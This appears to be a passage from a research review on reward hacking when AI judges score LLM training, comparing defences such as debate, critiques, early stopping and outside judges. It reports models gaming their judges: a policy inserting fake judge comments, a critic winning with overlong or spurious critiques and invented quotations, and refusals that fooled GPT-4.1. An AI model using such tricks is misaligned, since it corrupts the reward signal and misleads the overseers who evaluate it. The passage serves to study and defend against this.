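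The policy trained without an opponent learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its answers. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The policy trained by debate did not develop this trick, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the generator, so slower learning may account for some of the delay in hacking.

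The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every prompt, while the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with these limits, the critic used bold type and capitals and complained about trivial ambiguities. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was still rewarded for winning.

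When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the generator's answer. Letting the generator reply helped this weaker judge, but not the standard one. Critics that did not train alongside the generator gave results similar to or worse than using the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

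All of this evidence comes from mathematics. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* raises the concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate. A critic can point to a false step in a proof, but it has nothing as definite to point to in a dispute about an essay.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a single judgement instead of a whole training run. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was correct. In one version, the strong model also argued for its answer. In the other, a critic, another copy of the strong model, said whether it agreed and why. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's F1 score, averaged over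 correct and incorrect answers.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the other two, they were about equally good, so the critic had no more accurate verdict to give the judge. The strong model was better at checking answers than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough for a pairing to succeed.

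The judge also has to check what the critic says. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The two conditions were either both met or both unmet in each of the five pairings, so the results cannot show which matters more.

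The critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same.

A single critique provided nearly all of this benefit, because the useful information comes from the critic's independent check. The critic can point to something specific that the judge can test, such as an input on which the program fails. After reading the first critique, judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of the critic itself, so further argument could add little. Verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. In the unsuccessful pairings, extra rounds could not supply the missing advantage either.

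The low-compute version of the method therefore uses one answer, one independent critique and one verdict. It comes after a test on labelled examples that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues did not train a policy on the resulting verdicts, and the DeepMind experiment shows that a critic can learn to mislead during training. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability. According to the post's discussion, the gains also hold under Youden's index in all five successful settings, two of them in mathematics.

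### Stopping early and limiting drift

Early stopping can preserve more quality than changing the rubric. In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5%, about ten points above the late average when half the criteria were hidden. But the developer needs labels, a stronger judge or an early-warning signal, such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose, to find the peak.

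Early stopping also fails when the damage starts immediately. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer who stopped before that fall would have trained the model very little. Under ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3.

A KL penalty has a similar drawback, because it limits useful changes to the policy as well as harmful ones. With a coefficient of 0.04, appropriateness recovered only because the policy hardly learned, and coverage and answer length also returned towards their starting values.

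### Checks that never supply the reward

A judge whose scores aren't used for training can reveal hacking even if it is somewhat biased. If it always scores five points too high, its whole curve shifts up, but this bias can't make the curve fall while the training judge's curve rises. Yang and colleagues treat that divergence as the sign of hacking. They used their outside judge only every 20 steps because it cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

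The check fails if the policy learns to fool both judges, as happened with the refusals that GPT-4.1 rated highly. People can still find such a trick by reading a random sample of answers. If the trick appears in 5% of answers, reading 60 gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but if it appears in only 1%, the same chance requires about 300. The reader must also recognise the trick, which is harder when the answer looks correct.

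Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems as judges when they train the next generation, mainly because nearly all tasks have some part that a program can't check. They add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to grade quickly. In their plan, people would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

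### The defences compared

| Defence | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding criteria at random | Shortcuts that satisfy a fixed rubric | Moderate: two subjects and three model sizes, but quality still declines |
| Grouping criteria | Easy points that offset a serious omission | Moderate: repeated runs, but results stay below the untrained model on appropriateness |
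| Fixed criteria against known tricks | Self-praise and unfinished answers | Weak: examples without rates |
| New criteria during training | Faults and strengths that the first rubric misses | Moderate for better answers, weak for less hacking |
| Panel of judges | One judge's quirks | Weak: the judges share many errors |
| Debate training | A policy that persuades the judge of wrong answers | Moderate: a clear effect, but only in mathematics and with limits on the critic |
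| One independent critique | A weak judge that passes wrong answers | Moderate: three of five pairings, with no test in training |
| Early stopping | Decline late in training | Strong if an outside measure shows the peak, but no help against early damage |
| KL penalty | Drift from the starting model | Weak: it also prevents useful learning |
| Outside judges and human readers | Hacking that the training reward hides | Strong for detection, unless the policy fools the checker too |
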